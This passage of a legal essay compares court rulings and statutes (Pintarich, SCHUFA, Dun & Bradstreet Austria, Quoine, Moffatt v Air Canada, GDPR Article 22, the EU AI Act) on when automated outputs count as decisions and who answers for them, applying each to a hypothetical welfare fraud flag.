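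The majority in Pintarich's case took their test from an earlier case about a refugee tribunal. A member of the tribunal had signed his ruling and handed it in, and a late submission arrived the same day. Everybody agreed that he had made up his mind, so the only issue was whether he could still change it. Justice Kerr, who dissented, objected that a remark from that dispute couldn't settle whether an official can make a decision without meaning to. He would have asked whether Celantano was acting within the office's normal practices and whether people outside the office would understand the result as a decision. He compared the letter to one that an official dictates, gets back with a mistake in it, and signs without checking, and he thought the office could not disown that letter either.

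Kerr also doubted that such cases would stay rare. Australian agencies were already using automated systems for bulk decisions, and a law on business names expressly allowed computer programs to make decisions.

His view seems fairer to people who deal with an agency, because the majority's test lets the agency benefit from its own inattention. Under his view, a faulty template could cost the public a lot of money, but agencies have other ways to undo mistakes. The tax office could have argued that Celantano had made a decision but that it was legally invalid, and it chose not to.

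The majority's test might work differently in the benefits case. If the software suspended the decorator's payment by itself, there would be no mental process and so no decision, unless a statute said otherwise. This could help him, because the office may still owe him money it never decided to stop. But it could also leave him worse off if the law lets him appeal only against decisions.

If the caseworker confirmed the flag after eleven seconds, she probably did reach a conclusion. The trial judge had referred to "deliberation, assessment and/or analysis", but the majority didn't say how much thought a conclusion takes. They also conceded that their test may not suit every issue. In a case from Western Australia, two organisations had applied to hold a polo tournament on the same beach on the same day. The court held that by approving one application, the council had also decided to refuse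 the other, even without considering the refusal.

Australia's highest court declined to hear a further appeal, according to Sladen Legal's *ATO Decision Impact Statement on Pintarich*. The tax office now considers the ruling consistent with earlier authority.

### A score that counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Wagner warned in 2019 that such rules do not apply when a human approves the result without really reviewing it. In 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union closed part of this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually known as the SCHUFA case.

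SCHUFA is a private German company that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. After a lender turned down a woman whom the court calls OQ, she asked SCHUFA what it knew about her. It disclosed her score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

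The court disagreed and interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score leads banks to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases". Because the score played a determining role, producing it was itself an automated decision.

Otherwise, the court reasoned, people in OQ's position would have nobody to ask. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain it because it generally doesn't have the information. This is a good practical reason, especially for an office that buys scores from an outside developer. It is weaker for an office that runs its own model and can look up the score itself.

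Under the court's reasoning, a flag is probably already a decision if caseworkers confirm 663 of 670 flags, regardless of their job descriptions, but probably not if they confirm only 200. An office with a very accurate model could still argue that its caseworkers had relied on the files rather than the flags. The court didn't have to address this argument, because the question it received included the premise that the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The British welfare department could make the argument more easily than most, since its employees don't know which requests the model flagged.

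A flag that counts as a decision can still be lawful. The GDPR permits automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that national or EU law authorises. Its preamble mentions fraud monitoring as a possible purpose for such a law. The law must protect the people concerned, at least by letting them give their view, challenge the decision and have a human step in. The law firm Michalsons explains that the Court of Justice left it to the German court to determine whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring.

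### What an explanation must contain

People subject to an automated decision also have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". A woman in Vienna, whom the court calls CK, spent years trying to get this information. A mobile phone company had refused her a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit as too poor. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet sent her suggested that her credit was very good. The company also said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", which did little to explain the refusal.

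An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in 2019, but the Vienna authorities declined to enforce the ruling because they thought the company had already told her enough. She challenged this, and a second court appointed an expert to work out what information the company still had to give her. The expert's list included the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's explanation.

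The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this right, because most people could not understand them. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could be appropriate to tell people how much a change in their data would have changed the result.

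The letter telling the decorator that monthly reporting would have prevented his flag is an explanation of this kind. But he must also be able to understand which of his data the office used and how. A true statement about reporting schedules wouldn't be enough if his address and birthplace had also contributed to the flag.

The court also ruled that a company wanting to protect a trade secret must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. Austria could not keep its rule that trade secrets generally override the right of access.

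This procedure works when somebody has the explanation and is withholding it. It is much less useful if nobody can put a learned model's rule into words. The office would then have to rely on tests of how the model responds to different inputs. If those tests don't produce an intelligible account either, the office's safest course is to use a simpler model.

### What the programmer knew

Some disputes are about what somebody knew, which is a problem when a program acted, because a program doesn't know anything in the ordinary sense. In the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), two trading programs had made contracts with each other on a cryptocurrency exchange run by Quoine. B2C2, a trading firm, had given its program a fallback price of 10 bitcoins for one ether, another cryptocurrency, in case market data was missing. When a fault on Quoine's platform cut off the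 data, B2C2's program sold ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day.

Quoine argued that the buyers had traded by mistake and that B2C2 must have known. The judges looked for this knowledge in the person who had programmed B2C2's software. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* explains that their test was whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that anyone who accepted the program's offer would be acting under a mistake, and whether he acted to take advantage of that mistake. They considered what he knew from the time of programming until the contract was formed, whereas the trial judge had considered only his state of mind when he wrote the software. Four of the five judges found that he did not have the necessary knowledge, so Quoine was liable for cancelling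 the trades.

The later cut-off makes sense because someone who discovers a flaw after writing a program can still switch the program off. In the benefits case, a developer who learned in May that her model misreads a bank's new statements could not defend a mistake it made in June by saying that she hadn't known about the problem in January.

It is less clear whether the rest of the rule carries over to learned systems, because the court was dealing with deterministic programs. Clifford Chance's *Singapore Court of Appeal Allows Claims Against Cryptocurrency Exchange* (2020) defines these as programs that always give the same output for the same input and can't develop their own responses to varying conditions. A fraud model that stays fixed between retrainings arguably fits this definition, but a language-model agent that runs with some randomness does not.

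But the reason for the rule fits neither of them well. According to RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial*, the judges considered the programmer's knowledge relevant because a program is bound by the parameters its programmer sets and generally does only what he programmed it to do. B2C2's programmer had typed in the fallback price himself, so it was reasonable to ask what he expected to happen. But nobody typed in a rule against quarterly reporting, so a court that asked only whether the developer knew of that rule would nearly always find that she didn't, and understanding less about her model would make her legally safer.

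A court could avoid this by asking what the developer and the manager knew, and what they should have found out, about the model's likely mistakes. Turning down a test on self-employed people would then count against the manager. This would extend the Singapore rule considerably, because the judges were deciding when a mistake undoes a contract, a narrower question than whether an office took enough care.

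### The owner answers

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia didn't need to know how the airline's chatbot worked. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Another page on the website said the airline did not grant the reduction after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

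Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this a remarkable submission. The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the company was responsible for everything on it. Moffatt had no reason to suspect that one part of the website was less reliable than another. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

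Pintarich had also relied on a misleading letter that no official had read, but his lawyers argued that the letter was a decision. Moffatt only had to show that the company had carelessly misinformed him. Pintarich's lawyers tried to add arguments based on contract and on his reliance on the letter, but the Federal Court of Australia refused to allow them so late in the case and never ruled on whether they would have succeeded.

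An office that sends the decorator a letter therefore couldn't avoid liability just because a language model wrote it. But the ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it depended on a failure to take reasonable care. If a well-tested model misreads a new kind of bank statement, the decorator may be unable to prove carelessness. Holding the owner liable also doesn't show who in the office made the decision, or why.

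### Rules about human involvement

Legislators can settle some questions about who made a decision before a dispute arises, but several of their rules depend on how much a human contributed. Article 22 of the GDPR, for example, applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording it as a list of the cases in which such decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

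The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed Britain's version of the GDPR. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about somebody. The Act also allows more automated decisions than before, provided people can learn about them, contest them and have a human intervene. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as information about health.

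"Meaningful" suits the benefits case better than "solely", because a click after eleven seconds is human involvement but hardly meaningful. Much will depend on which decision a court examines. A British official who reads a file and refuses an advance may be meaningfully involved in the refusal, but she had no part in putting the payment on hold before she opened the file. The department could reply that a delay of a day or so isn't significant enough to count, but this would be harder to say about a claimant who waited three weeks and missed his rent.

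The EU's AI Act regulates how AI systems are designed as well as how they are used. It classifies certain uses as high-risk, including systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to reduce or withdraw those benefits. Article 14 requires developers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and remain aware of automation bias. A caseworker therefore gets warnings and a way to override the system, but human checks often fail for reasons that a developer can't remove, such as time pressure.

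Article 86 is more useful to the decorator. It applies when a deployer (the organisation using the system) makes a decision that significantly affects somebody "on the basis of" the output of a high-risk system. That person can ask the deployer to explain clearly the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22, this doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so an office can't avoid it by having somebody confirm the flags. The wording also treats the deployer as the one who decides. But the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 86 relies on the same classification, so claimants may not be able to use it before then.

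California banned firing decisions made by AI alone in September 2026. Such a ban raises the same difficulty as Article 22, because an employer may try to comply by having a manager approve each dismissal without reviewing it.

### How the rules compare

The table applies the rules from the court cases to two versions of the decorator's story.

| What the rule looks for | The software stopped the payment by itself | The caseworker confirmed the flag after eleven seconds |
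|---|---|---|
| A mental process (majority in *Pintarich*) | Nobody made a decision | She probably made one |
| The outward appearance of a decision (Kerr's dissent) | The office made one if its letter reads like one | The same |
| Decisive influence (SCHUFA) | Stopping the payment was an automated decision | The flag was itself a decision if caseworkers confirm nearly all of them |
| The programmer's knowledge (*Quoine*) | It depends on what the developer knew before the payment stopped | The same |
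| Ownership (*Moffatt*) | The office answers if it was careless | The same |

Some of these verdicts are compatible because the rules settle different things. The first three determine whether there was a decision and what it consisted of. *Quoine* is about whose knowledge counts, and *Moffatt* is about who pays. A court could find that the flag was an automated decision, order the office to explain it, and hold the office liable for testing the model carelessly.

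The mental-process rule and the decisive-influence rule are harder to reconcile. A payment stopped by software may not count as a decision under the first, but under the second it is the kind of decision that people need protection from. The difference comes partly from the purposes of the two laws. The Australian judges had to determine whether an official had used a power that Parliament gave to officials, while the European judges were interpreting a law meant to protect people from automated processing. The European rule is usually more helpful to a welfare claimant because it gives him a decision to challenge even if no official thought about his case.

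It also depends on evidence that is easier to check. In Pintarich's case, the main evidence about Celantano's thoughts came from Celantano himself, supported by his notes of the phone calls and his later actions. A claimant can rarely contradict an official's account of her own thinking, but he can ask a court to order the office to disclose how many flags its caseworkers rejected last year.
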